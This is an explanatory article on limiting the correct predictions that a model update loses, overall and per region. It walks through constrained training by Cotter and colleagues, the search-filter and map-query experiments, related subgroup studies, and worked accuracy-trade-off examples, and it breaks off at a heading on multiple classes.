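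A new model can lose a correct prediction even when it gives the correct class a higher probability than the old model did. Suppose the old model gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the other two classes 35% and 25%. The new model gives the correct class 45% but gives one of the others 50%, so it predicts the wrong class.

Replacing one wrong answer with another does not count as a loss either. Such changes, which Adam and colleagues call benign, can still cause harm, depending on how people use the answers. If a model for skin conditions used to mistake eczema for psoriasis and now mistakes it for melanoma, the patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy.

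The definition also assumes that each model gives a fixed answer to each question. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90% of the time. If a team runs it twice and treats the second run as a new model, the second run will appear to have lost about 10% of the correct answers, although the model has not changed. Comparing the old model with itself shows how much of the measured loss is due to chance.

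Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, addressed this problem by asking each model every question ten times. The study compared small language models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli then applied the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. For each question, the index is the change in the share of correct answers divided by the standard error of that change. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the index was above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for 5% significance.

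For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared these results with the usual method, in which each model answers once, always choosing the most likely next word. The usual method found 329 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Repeated answers showed no reliable change on 83 of these (25%). The usual method missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions with a reliable change. These figures count both improvements and losses. The paper's abstract describes the 25% as the share of unchanged questions that were wrongly flagged, but that share was about 5%.

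The comparison does not prove the single-answer method wrong. If users always receive the most likely answer, they experience any change in that answer, even one that random sampling would have hidden. Sheng and Lu use such single answers because they are reproducible. Repeated sampling is more suitable when users receive randomly varying answers.

Some uncertainty remains, however. To check whether chance could explain the losses, Cacioli repeatedly shuffled the labels that showed which answers came from the old model and which from the new one. For the Llama pair, 270 questions had reliably worse answers after the update, more than the 229 that marked the top 5% of shuffled results. For the Qwen pair, 254 questions did, fewer than the corresponding threshold of 299, so chance could explain that number of losses.

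The changes also differed by subject. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but in physics it improved on about two questions for every three it got worse on. Qwen 3 was 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law.

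## How is a separate limit imposed in each region during training?

Suppose an old classifier made 9,000 correct predictions in region 1 and 500 in region 2. A new classifier loses 180 of them in region 1 and 150 in region 2. Its overall loss-only churn is 330 out of 9,500, or about 3.5%, so it meets a 5% limit. But it has lost 2% of the correct predictions in region 1 and 30% of those in region 2.

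The overall rate is an average of the regional rates, weighted by the number of old correct predictions in each region, so region 2 hardly affects it. Separate 5% limits allow up to 450 losses in region 1 and 25 in region 2. Together these are 5% of all old correct predictions, so a classifier that meets both regional limits also meets the overall one.

Ordinary training can correct errors in one region while losing correct predictions in another, because it reduces the average error over all examples. For example, a change that corrects 200 errors in region 1 but loses 150 correct predictions in region 2 reduces that average.

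### The limit for one region

Let D_r be the labelled examples from region r. With the counts defined earlier, the limit for that region is:

(c⁺(D_r[h = −1, y = −1]) + c⁻(D_r[h = 1, y = 1])) / |D_r[h = y]| ≤ κ_r

This applies the earlier definition to one region, dividing by the number of the old classifier's correct predictions in that region. κ_r is the region's limit, for example 0.05.

Cotter and colleagues call this kind of requirement a rate constraint. It limits a weighted sum of how often the new classifier predicts positive or negative on chosen sets of examples. Suppose that the 500 old correct predictions in region 2 consist of 200 negative examples and 300 positive ones. The new classifier labels 90 of the 200 positive (45%) and 60 of the 300 negative (20%). The region's loss rate is then:

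(200/500) × 0.45 + (300/500) × 0.20 = 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 stay the same throughout training. This makes loss-only churn easier to limit than the win-loss ratio, whose divisor, the number of losses, changes with the new classifier. Cotter and colleagues can still write a minimum win-loss ratio as a rate constraint, but warn that it is harder to analyse how well this constraint carries over to new data.

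A limit can be checked on different examples from those used to train the classifier. Goh and colleagues describe a team that trains on a biased sample of labelled examples, while requiring the classifier to find at least 90% of the positives in a small, unbiased sample from each of 50 countries. A team could limit the number of lost correct predictions in each region in the same way.

### Choosing the limits and the regions

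Limits can differ between regions. In an example from Cotter and colleagues about total churn, a team sets a tight limit for Norway and a loose one for Vietnam. The team might do this because evaluating changed predictions costs more in Norway, or because the old classifier leaves less room for improvement there.

The argument about room for improvement also applies to loss-only churn, because where the old classifier makes few errors, there are few possible gains to justify any losses. The argument about cost is weaker. A fresh test requires a label for every changed prediction, and a loss-only limit does not restrict gains, so the team might have many changed predictions to label in Norway even with a tight limit on losses there.

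The regional limits do not protect cases that belong to no region. In the search-result experiment by Cotter and colleagues, some examples came from outside all ten regions. These examples still counted towards the training error, but the limits would have allowed the new classifier to lose every correct prediction among them. A team can protect such cases by treating them together as one more region. Cotter and colleagues may have done something similar, since a summary in their paper lists eleven loss-only limits for this experiment, although their description mentions only ten.

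Groups can also overlap. In another experiment, Cotter and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business. They set requirements for each of 16 countries, for chains and for other businesses, so a single example could count towards two requirements.

The classifier needs a way to tell the regions apart. For the search-result filter, the inputs included ten yes/no features, one for each region. Without them, two cases that differed only in region would always receive the same prediction, and keeping a correct prediction in one region could prevent the classifier from correcting an error in the other.

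The old classifier is certain to meet every regional limit because it loses none of its own correct predictions, so the training problem has a solution whenever the new type of model can reproduce those predictions. Other requirements lack this guarantee. Goh and colleagues warn that requiring correct predictions on a set of "egregious examples" can make the problem impossible to solve. A loss-only limit could also be impossible to meet if the new model is a simpler type than the old one, or no longer receives a feature that the old one used. In the search-result experiment, the old and new filters were the same type.

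### Why training cannot use the count directly

Neural networks and many similar models learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The model gives each example a score and predicts positive if the score is zero or higher.

This calculation doesn't work for a count of losses. Suppose the old classifier got a positive example right and the new model gives it a score of 0.3. If a small change in the weights lowers the score to 0.29, the prediction is still positive and the number of losses is the same. The number changes only when a score crosses zero, and then it jumps by one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction in which to move the weights.

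The usual solution is to replace the count with a function that slopes. A common choice is the hinge, which for a positive example is max(0, 1 − score):

| Score of a positive example that the old classifier got right | Losses counted | Hinge value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| −3.0 | 1 | 4.0 |

The hinge value falls steadily as a low score rises, so gradient descent can reduce it. It is never below the true count, so a model that keeps the hinge value within the limit also keeps the true count within it.

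A model can meet the true limit and still exceed the limit on the hinge. If it gave each of these examples a score of 0.9, it would lose none of them, but the average hinge value would be 0.1, twice a 5% limit. A single prediction with a score of −3 counts as four losses. A program that uses only the hinge may therefore reduce accuracy to prevent losses that the true limit allows.

Goh and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in 2016, in the forerunner of this method. That earlier method trains only linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. They replaced the abrupt switch at zero with a ramp, so that the probability of a positive prediction rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the score goes from −0.5 to 0.5. The expected number of changed predictions then varies continuously with the weights.

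Their program starts from a classifier that already meets the limits. It replaces the ramp with a simpler function that is never below it and equals it at the current solution, solves this easier problem with standard software, and repeats. Each round produces a classifier that still meets the limits and is at least as good as the last, but the final result depends on the starting point. Cotter and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the 2016 method, later called it "a bit slow" and difficult to use with more than a handful of constraints.

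### A game between the model and the multipliers

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2019) describes a method that uses the hinge only where training needs a slope. The method treats training as a game between two players, both parts of the same program. One adjusts the model's weights, and the other adjusts a multiplier for each region, a number that sets how heavily the region's losses count against the model.

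In the simpler of two versions that Cotter and colleagues tested, each round has four steps:

1. The program adds the training error to a charge for each region, which is the region's multiplier times the hinge version of its loss rate. It moves the model's weights slightly to reduce this total.
2. It counts the actual losses in each region, without the hinge, and subtracts the limit from the loss rate. The result is the region's violation, which is negative if the region is within its limit.
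3. It multiplies each violation by a step size and adds the result to that region's multiplier. If this would make the multiplier negative, the program sets it to zero.
4. It saves the model and begins the next round.

For example, region 2 has a loss rate of 30% and a limit of 5%, so its violation is 0.25. If its multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 2, the new multiplier is:

0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.0

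In the next round, losses in region 2 count twice as heavily. Region 1 has a loss rate of 2%, so its violation is −0.03. If its multiplier was also 0.5, the multiplier falls to 0.44. The multipliers keep changing, rising in regions where the loss rate is above the limit and falling in regions where it is below.

The program can use true counts in the third step because adjusting a multiplier requires no gradient with respect to the model's weights. The penalty for a region is its multiplier times its violation, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to the multiplier is the violation itself, which the program only has to measure.

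The caption of the paper's simpler algorithm assigns the hinge to the multipliers and the true counts to the model. Cotter and colleagues' advice to practitioners assigns them the other way round, as described here. This is the workable arrangement, because the true counts have no slope for the model to learn from.

The multipliers can give a small region a large influence. Suppose the training set holds 12,500 examples, so a single error adds 1/12,500 to the error rate. Losing one of the 500 old correct predictions in region 2 adds 1/500 to that region's loss rate. With a multiplier of 1, the penalty for this loss is 25 times the penalty for an ordinary error. In region 1, which has 9,000 old correct predictions, it would be only about 1.4 times as large with the same multiplier.

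In the business-matching experiment, Cotter and colleagues compared mixtures of models that met all the requirements on the training data. The training error was 24.1% when they used the hinge for both players, and 17.5% when they used true counts for the multipliers in the more elaborate version of the method.

Relying on the hinge can also cause the opposite problem, leaving requirements unmet. In the map-query experiment, which applied the "not worse off" requirement in ten regions, the worst region was 1.9 percentage points short on the training data after training with no constraints, and 1.8 points short after training with the hinge for both players. The elaborate version with true counts met all ten requirements.

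In six of the paper's seven experiments, the simpler version produced a mixture with lower training error than the hinge-only mixture and a violation that was no larger. On new data, higher accuracy often came with larger violations, and Cotter and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

### Limits instead of penalties

A multiplier works like a penalty, and a team could choose the penalties by hand. The team would multiply each region's loss rate by a fixed weight, add the results to the training error, train the model, and check whether the loss rates were acceptable.

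The right weights are hard to find. Cotter and colleagues point out that penalties for different goals can interact in unexpected ways, particularly if the goals apply to different datasets. Raising the weight for one region changes the model, which changes the losses in other regions and therefore the weights they need. With ten regions and three possible weights for each, trying every combination would take 59,049 training runs.

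A limit means the same thing regardless of how many other limits there are. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must find 80% of the positive cases in India. A product manager can understand a rule that no region may lose more than 5% of its correct predictions, and an engineer can check it. Neither can tell from a penalty weight of 0.7 how many correct predictions the region will lose.

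Weights also go out of date. Goh and colleagues note that teams often give extra weight to examples that a classifier must not get wrong. Too much weight distorts the classifier's predictions on similar cases, too little doesn't fix the problem, and the ideal amount changes as the team adds data and features. A 5% limit can stay the same across updates, while the program finds new multipliers each time.

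Some penalties apply only when a region exceeds its limit, but these work poorly when training on small batches of examples. Suppose a region is exactly at its 5% limit and each batch contains four of its old correct predictions. Most batches will contain no losses, so their measured violation will be −5 percentage points. A batch with one loss will have a measured violation of +20 points. These errors average to zero, so a multiplier that responds to both positive and negative violations will stay roughly constant. A penalty that ignores negative violations will average more than zero, as if the region were over its limit. To avoid this, the program would have to go through all the region's examples at every step.

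Limits still require tuning. The team has to decide how many losses are acceptable. It also has to choose two step sizes, one for the model and one for the multipliers, regardless of the number of regions. Cotter and colleagues chose the step sizes by trying values that differed by factors of ten.

### What the method guarantees

Cotter and colleagues proved a guarantee for the more elaborate version, which they call the proxy-Lagrangian. A Lagrangian is a sum of the quantity to be minimised and the weighted violations, and the "proxy" is the hinge that stands in for the true count. In this version, the regional multipliers and a weight on the training error always add up to 1. With w₀ as the weight on the training error and w_r as the multiplier for region r, the two players have different aims:

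- The model player minimises w₀ × training error + the sum over regions of w_r × (hinge loss rate − κ_r).
- The multiplier player maximises the sum over regions of w_r × (true loss rate − κ_r).

When a region exceeds its limit, its share of the weight grows and the share left for the training error shrinks. For example, with a single region, a violation of 0.25 and a step size of 2, one update raises the region's share from 50% to about 56%.

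The proof requires the multiplier player to have low "swap regret", meaning that it could not have done much better over all of training by consistently replacing one choice with another, for example by giving region 5 all the weight it gave to region 3. The simpler version meets only the weaker standard that no fixed set of multipliers would have done much better, and it has no guarantee.

The guarantee applies to a random mixture of the models saved during training. For each new case, the program draws one of these models at random and uses its prediction. It is more likely to draw models from rounds that put a high weight on the training error, when the limits were mostly being met. On average over these draws, no region exceeds its limit by more than a small amount, and the training error is close to that of the best model that meets the hinge version of every limit. A model that meets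 the true limits but not all the hinge versions could be more accurate.

The proof also requires the program to find, in each round, a model whose weighted total is close to the lowest possible, an ability that Cotter and colleagues call "an optimization oracle". Gradient descent can provide a similar guarantee if the training error and the hinge limits are convex functions of the weights, as they can be with linear classifiers. Convex functions have no low points above the minimum where the program could get stuck. Neural networks don't have this property, so the guarantee doesn't cover networks trained by gradient descent, including those that Cotter and colleagues trained.

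Finally, the guarantee is useful only if some model meets the hinge version of every limit with room to spare. A copy of the old classifier with all its scores multiplied by a large number can usually do this. The multiplication leaves its predictions unchanged but moves the scores far enough from zero that the hinge value of every old correct prediction becomes zero. For this to work, the new type of model must be able to produce such large scores.

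Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee is weak for a small limit. For m regions and T rounds, the average violation in any region is at most ε / w̄₀, where w̄₀ is the average weight on the training error and:

ε = 2b √((m + 1) ln(m + 1) / T)

Here b is the largest possible violation, which is 0.95 for a 5% limit. With ten regions and a million rounds, ε is about 0.01, or 1 percentage point. But even with a perfect oracle and a training error that ranges from 0 to 1, the proof guarantees only that w̄₀ is at least about 0.04. Dividing ε by this gives a maximum violation of about 25 points. Reducing that to 2 points takes about 100 million rounds.

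This is a worst case, and the actual violation may be much smaller. A team can measure it by counting the correct predictions lost in each region of its training data. The proof gives reason to expect that the method will eventually meet the limits, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will. It also doesn't address whether limits that hold on the training data will hold on new data.

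### Why the result is a mixture of models

The guarantee covers a mixture because there may be no single model on which the two players can settle. Suppose that there is one region with a 5% limit, and that the program has only two models to choose from:

| | Training error | Loss-only churn in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20% | 9% |
| Model Q | 30% | 1% |
| Half P, half Q | 25% | 5% |

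Model P is 4 points over the limit and model Q is 4 points under it. With a multiplier of λ, the total is 0.20 + 0.04λ for P and 0.30 − 0.04λ for Q. When λ is below 1.25, P has the lower total, so the program selects P and then raises the multiplier because P breaks the limit. When λ is above 1.25, the program selects Q and then lowers the multiplier because Q is within the limit, so the process never settles on either model.

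Using each model half the time meets the limit exactly and gives an error of 25%. Q is the only model that meets the limit on its own, and its error is 30%.

Cotter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict reoffending, with limits intended to make it treat groups defined by race and sex more equally. Here too, the error and the violations went up and down during training, so the last model can be a poor choice. When both players used the hinge, the last network broke the limits on the training data by more than a network trained without any limits.

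A mixture has a disadvantage for users who rely on the old classifier's correct predictions. Suppose the old classifier got a case right, but P gets it wrong and Q gets it right. A user who submits this case repeatedly will get the right answer only about half the time. The mixture meets the 5% limit on average, even though P, which makes half of the predictions, does not meet it on its own.

### Reducing the mixture to a few models, or to one

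Training can produce thousands of saved models, which would be impractical to store and test. Cotter and colleagues reduce their number with a linear program, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Here it chooses the probability of using each saved model to minimise the average training error, while keeping the average violation in each region at or below a chosen tolerance. It uses true losses, not hinge values.

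The solution never needs more than m + 1 models for m limits. With T saved models there are T probabilities to find, and a linear program has a best solution at a corner, where at least T of the restrictions hold exactly. One of these is that the probabilities add up to 1, and at most m are regional limits. The rest, at least T − m − 1, must be restrictions that keep a probability from being negative. When such a restriction holds exactly, the probability is zero, so at most m + 1 models are in use.

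With ten regional limits, the final mixture therefore contains at most 11 models. If only three regions are exactly at their limits, it contains at most four. The final mixture's average training error is no higher than the original mixture's, as long as the original was within the same tolerance.

A team may still not want to deploy 11 models and choose between them at random. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures take more memory and are harder to test and debug, and that people may consider a random decision less fair. They therefore also tested the single best model from each training run. To find it, they ranked the saved models by training error and by their violation in the worst region, with 1 as the best rank. They took the worse of each model's two ranks and chose the model for which this was lowest, using the lower error to break ties. The table gives an invented example:

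| Saved model | Training error | Violation in worst region | Error rank | Violation rank | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 6 points over | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 point over | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 31% | Exactly at limit | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 35% | 2 points under | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Models 2 and 3 tie, and the rule selects model 2 because its error is lower. No other model is better on both measures, but model 2 breaks the limit. The rule also gives model 4 a better violation rank than model 3, although both meet the limit. A team that must meet the limit on its training data should exclude models 1 and 2 and then choose model 3, which has the lowest error of the rest.

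The best single model did well in practice. With the elaborate version of the method, it was never worse than the reduced mixture on both error and violations at once in Cotter and colleagues' seven experiments. In the map-query experiment, the linear program gave all the weight to the best single model, so the mixture and the single model had identical results. Cotter and colleagues also mention that Agarwal and colleagues, who trained classifiers under fairness limits, found single models generally as good as mixtures on test data.

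The last model was a less reliable choice. On test data, it was worse than the best one in four of the seven experiments and similar in the other three.

Cotter and colleagues therefore recommend either the elaborate version with the reduced mixture or the simpler version with the best single model. The simpler option has no guarantee, but it produces a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same case. It also lets the program save storage by discarding any saved model that another one beats on both training error and violation.

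## What happened when ten regions each had a 5% limit?

Cotter and colleagues tested regional limits on a filter for Google's search results. For each query, the filter immediately discards candidate results it classifies as too irrelevant to show. The researchers wanted a more accurate filter that would lose at most 5% of the old one's correct predictions in each of ten geographic regions.

The experiment used 1,282,532 labelled examples for training, 183,219 for choosing settings such as step sizes, and 366,440 for the final test. Each filter combined 50 lattices, which are small look-up tables that calculate a score by interpolating between stored values. Each lattice used 6 of the 16 features. For 14 of the features, a higher value could move the score in only one direction. This rule added 9,740 restrictions to the training problem, but the program could still meet the regional limits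 on the training data.

The update changed what the filter learned to predict but kept the same data and type of model. The old filter had learned to predict a grade between −1 and 1 for each result, with the smallest possible squared error. The sign of the predicted grade determined whether the filter classified the result as positive or negative. For the new filter, the researchers converted the grades into positive and negative labels before training, so that training could aim directly at fewer wrong decisions.

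These two aims can conflict. Suppose three results look identical to the model and have grades of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.8. Their average is 0.2, so a filter trained on the grades calls all three positive and gets two wrong. A filter trained on the converted labels calls all three negative and gets only the third wrong, but that counts as a loss because the old filter had it right.

### The update without limits

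The old filter was wrong on 39.72% of the test examples. Without limits, the new one was wrong on 27.61%, which amounts to about 44,000 more correct predictions. But in the worst region it lost about 37% of the old filter's correct predictions, exceeding the 5% limit by 32.27 percentage points. Cotter and colleagues call the similar violation on the training data "horrendous".

They do not report whether the new filter was less accurate than the old one in that region. If the old filter was right on 60.28% of cases there, as it was overall, the losses alone would have reduced accuracy by 22.5 points. To offset them, the new filter would have had to correct 57% of the old one's errors there.

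### The update with limits

Cotter and colleagues then trained the filter under the limits in three ways. Two were the elaborate and simpler versions of their method, which use true counts, and the third used the hinge alone. For each way, they tested the best single model, the last model, a random mixture of all the saved models, and the reduced mixture of a few models.

The table shows the percentage of old correct predictions lost in the worst region, and how much of the 12.11-point improvement remained:

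| Training | Model used | Test error | Worst region's losses, training data | Worst region's losses, test data | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | – | 27.61% | 36.6% | 37.3% | 100% |
| True counts, elaborate | Best single model | 31.86% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 65% |
| | Last model | 31.95% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| | All saved models | 32.17% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 62% |
| | Reduced mixture | 32.39% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 61% |
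| True counts, simpler | Best single model | 31.90% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 65% |
| | Last model | 32.78% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 57% |
| | All saved models | 33.09% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 55% |
| | Reduced mixture | 32.43% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 60% |
| Hinge only | Best single model | 34.09% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 46% |
| | Last model | 36.30% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 28% |
| | All saved models | 36.65% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 25% |
| | Reduced mixture | 33.69% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 50% |

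The best single model from the elaborate version had the lowest error of any model trained under limits. It kept 65% of the improvement, or about 29,000 of the 44,000 additional correct predictions, and reduced losses in the worst region from 37.3% to 6.6%, still 1.56 points over the limit. The hinge-only reduced mixture met the limit on the test data and kept 50% of the improvement, or about 22,000 predictions.

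The 65% figure comes from a model that broke the 5% limit, so it does not show the effect of meeting that limit. The model had already lost 5.8% in the worst region on the training data, but it could still be chosen because the rule for choosing the best model does not exclude those that break the limit. A team that had to stay within 5% could not have used it.

The reduced mixtures allow a fairer comparison, since all three lost 5.0% of the old correct predictions in the worst region on the training data. On the test data, the hinge-only mixture had 1.3 points more error than the elaborate version's mixture, but its loss in the worst region was 1.4 points lower. All eight results based on true counts broke the limit on the test data, and all four hinge-only results met it. Some hinge-only models stayed much further below the limit than necessary. The mixture of all the saved models lost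 only about half of what the limit allowed, and kept a quarter of the improvement.

The experiment may slightly overstate how much the limits hurt performance, because Cotter and colleagues chose the model size and training length to work well without limits and kept both the same when they added the limits.

### What the filter experiment leaves open

The published results give only the worst region's losses. The other nine regions could have lost almost as many correct predictions or very few, so the results do not show how many correct predictions the limits saved in total. The worst region's losses could also fall from 37% to 6.6% while another region's rose from 1% to 6%.

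In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) recommend reporting performance for each group after an update. They point out that a gap between two groups can narrow because the classifier gets worse for the group it used to serve better. The same advice would apply to regions.

It is also unclear whether an eleventh limit protected cases outside the ten regions.

Cotter and colleagues tried only one limit, so their experiment cannot show the effect of a 2% or 10% limit. Goh and colleagues had earlier tested a range of limits on total churn. At every limit, their best classifiers changed fewer predictions and were more accurate than a standard linear classifier with an adjusted threshold. Except at the tightest limit, they also changed far fewer predictions than allowed. But those limits applied to gains as well as losses, and to the whole dataset rather than to each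 region.

Cotter and colleagues released their training code, but other researchers cannot repeat the filter experiment because the search data are private. The experiment also did not measure any effect on users. A loss could mean that the new filter discarded a useful result, which the user would never see, or kept an irrelevant one, which the user could skip.

### Ten limits on accuracy instead of losses

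In their map-query experiment, Cotter and colleagues applied the "not worse off" requirement in ten regions. The classifier had to recognise which queries call for a map, such as "coffee near me" but not "coffee health benefits". The experiment used 420,000 training examples and 120,000 test examples.

In this experiment, accuracy was higher with the limits. The elaborate version's best model misclassified 29.97% of test examples, compared with 31.04% for a classifier trained without limits.

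The model trained with limits also had lower error on the training data, 29.5% compared with 30.9% for the model trained without them. Limits only rule out models, so they cannot reduce the lowest training error that is achievable. Training without limits must therefore have failed to find a better model.

The multipliers may have helped the program find that model by giving more weight to regions where the classifier did badly. Extra tuning may also have helped, since the researchers tuned two step sizes for training with limits and only one for training without them. The simpler and hinge-only versions had errors between 30.99% and 31.24%, about the same as without limits, so the result does not show that regional limits generally raise accuracy.

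No version met all ten limits on the test data. The elaborate version's best model was 1.76 points less accurate than the old classifier in its worst region, compared with 3.19 points for the model trained without limits.

"Not worse off" is also easier to combine with higher accuracy than a loss-only limit is, because gains can offset losses.

### Later experiments with subgroups

More recent studies have looked at groups defined by demographics or image type. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) compared models with similar accuracy and found that changed predictions can fall unevenly across demographic groups. Choosing a model to make group averages more equal tends to change more predictions in the smaller group, because each change there shifts the average more. The study counted all changes, both gains and losses.

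A single limit on churn does not control where the changes occur. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) sets one such limit, on the share of all predictions that differ from the old classifier's, although its method can combine several constraints.

Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, measured losses separately in each group. They trained old image classifiers on 40% of the training data. They then trained new ones on the same images plus all the remaining images from one part of the data, to imitate a company that collects new data unevenly.

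They trained the old classifier either with ordinary training, which minimises the average error, or with protective training, which prioritises the group with the worst results. They trained the new classifier either with ordinary training or with a method that prioritises the group whose average error score has improved least compared with the old classifier's.

The table shows losses in the worst group as a percentage of all its test images, averaged over the different choices of which images to add:

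| Images | Old classifier's training | Losses after ordinary update | Losses after update that compares groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Ordinary | 6.8% | 4.7% |
| | Protective | 48.4% | 4.2% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| | Protective | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| | Protective | 15.8% | 11.2% |

The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in four groups defined by hair colour and gender. The protective old classifier was right on at least 90% of every group. Replacing it with one trained in the ordinary way lost more than half of the old classifier's correct predictions in the worst group. The ordinary old classifier was right on only 37% of its worst group, so it had fewer correct predictions there to lose.

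These results suggest that the 37% losses in the Google experiment may have occurred because the aim of training also changed between the old and new filters. Retraining a filter with the same aim might lose far fewer correct predictions, though Cotter and colleagues did not test this.

The method that compares groups reduced losses in every row of the table, but a team could not use it to set a fixed limit such as 5%. Bertran and colleagues also tried comparing the new and old classifiers on each image. On the CelebA images, with a protective old classifier, this method still lost correct predictions on 41.1% of the worst group.

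Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) did set a limit for each group in *Balancing Act*. Like Cotter and colleagues, they used true counts to adjust the multipliers. They studied pruning, which removes most of a network's weights so that the network can run on devices such as smartphones. They limited changes in accuracy rather than losses, requiring the change in each group's accuracy to be at most a chosen number of points worse than the change in overall accuracy.

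One test used a network that classified faces by race, with 90% of its weights removed. The groups were defined by race and gender, and the limit was 3 points. After ordinary retraining, the worst group's accuracy on the training images had fallen by 10.0 points more than the overall accuracy. The limits reduced this gap to 1.0 point. They had a smaller effect on test images, where the gap was 2.3 points with the limits and 3.1 without.

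They also tried 100 groups, one for each class in the CIFAR-100 image collection, with a limit of 2 points. The worst group was within the limit on the training images, at 1.6 points, but was at 13.8 points on the test images, hardly better than the 14.3 points after retraining without limits.

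## How much accuracy does the limit cost, and why?

A 5% limit on total churn allows accuracy to rise by at most 5 points. A limit on losses alone does not cap the gain, because a perfect classifier would correct every old error and lose no correct predictions. In the search-result experiment, the hinge-only reduced mixture stayed within its 5% loss-only limit on the test data and improved accuracy by 6 points, more than a 5% limit on total churn would have allowed.

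A loss-only limit reduces accuracy when the new classifier cannot distinguish the old classifier's correct predictions from its errors. Correcting the errors then also means losing some correct predictions, which the limit restricts.

### When is it worth reversing an old prediction?

Take a group of cases that have the same features and the same old prediction. With two classes, the new classifier can either keep that prediction or reverse it. Let p be the probability that the old prediction is right. Reversing it corrects an error with probability 1 − p and causes a loss with probability p, so the expected change in accuracy is:

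(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Without a limit, reversing the prediction raises accuracy whenever p is below one half. With a limit, each loss carries an extra charge. If a loss counts as λ errors on top of the ordinary one, reversing is worthwhile only when 1 − 2p − λp is positive, or in other words when:

p < 1 / (2 + λ)

Here λ is the region's multiplier, converted into the penalty for a single case. In the earlier example, where the old classifier made 9,000 correct predictions in one region and 500 in the other, a multiplier of 1 made λ about 1.4 in the large region and 25 in the small one. The new classifier should therefore reverse an old prediction if that prediction's chance of being right is below 30% in the large region or below 4% in the small one.

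### A worked example

Suppose a region has 1,000 cases and the old classifier gets 700 of them right. It does badly on three groups of 100 cases:

| Cases | Old classifier right | Gains if reversed | Losses if reversed | Net change | Net change per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 5 of 100 | 95 | 5 | +90 | +18 |
| Group 2 | 30 of 100 | 70 | 30 | +40 | +1.33 |
| Group 3 | 45 of 100 | 55 | 45 | +10 | +0.22 |
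| All others | 620 of 700 | 80 | 620 | −540 | −0.87 |

Without a limit, the best classifier reverses all three groups and is 84% accurate, but it loses 80 old correct predictions, or 11.4%. A 5% limit allows 35 losses, exactly enough to reverse groups 1 and 2. Accuracy is then 83%, so the limit reduces the possible gain from 14 points to 13. Reversing group 3 as well would add the remaining point but lose 45 more old correct predictions.

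A limit on total churn would lead the classifier to reverse the groups in the same order. If each changed prediction carries a charge of μ errors, reversing is worthwhile when 1 − 2p is greater than μ, and that again favours the cases with the lowest p. The two kinds of limit differ in how far down the list the classifier can go:

| Limit | Best accuracy, total churn | Best accuracy, loss-only churn |
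|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.9% | 79.3% |
| 5% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 83.8% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 84.0% |

Some of these figures require the classifier to reverse the predictions for only part of a group. For example, a 5% limit on total churn allows 50 changes, so the classifier reverses the predictions for a random half of group 1.

A 20% limit on total churn and a 5% limit on losses lead to the same best classifier here, but the churn limit gives users less assurance. A worse classifier could meet it while losing 200 of the old classifier's correct predictions, or 29% of them.

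A limit of zero can also prevent large gains in accuracy. In the example, every group contains some predictions that the old classifier got right, so a zero limit would rule out all changes and leave accuracy at 70%. Allowing just five losses raises it to 79%.

New information reduces the accuracy lost to the limit. Suppose a new feature splits group 3 into 50 cases on which the old classifier is right 5 times and 50 on which it is right 40 times. The new classifier can reverse the old predictions on the first 50 cases and lose only 5 correct ones. Under the same 5% limit, accuracy rises from 83.0% to 86.3%. An update that adds useful features should therefore lose less accuracy to the limit than one that, like the search filter's, retrains on the same features.

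There is also a maximum amount of accuracy a team can lose by meeting the limit. If the best classifier without a limit loses 11.4% of old correct predictions, a team can use it on a random 44% of cases and keep the old classifier for the rest. This mixture loses 5% of old correct predictions and keeps 44% of the improvement. For the search filter, whose worst region lost 37.3%, the same calculation guarantees only 13% of the improvement. Training under the limit kept much more than that because it selects which predictions to change instead of changing them at random.

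### The extra cost of separate regions

When each region has its own limit, λ differs from one region to another. Suppose the region in the example is at its 5% limit, and a second region's limit is so tight that the classifier has to keep predictions like those in group 1. Allowing one more loss in the second region would add 18 correct predictions, and allowing one fewer in the first would remove only 1.33. Each allowed loss that the team moved from the first region to the second would therefore add almost 17 correct predictions overall.

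Separate limits prevent this exchange. With them, the new classifier can also reverse a prediction in one region and keep one in another, even though both have a 20% chance of being right. A team that wants only the highest total accuracy for a given number of losses should use a single limit. Regional limits make sense if users in one region should not bear extra losses to benefit users elsewhere.

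### Several classes

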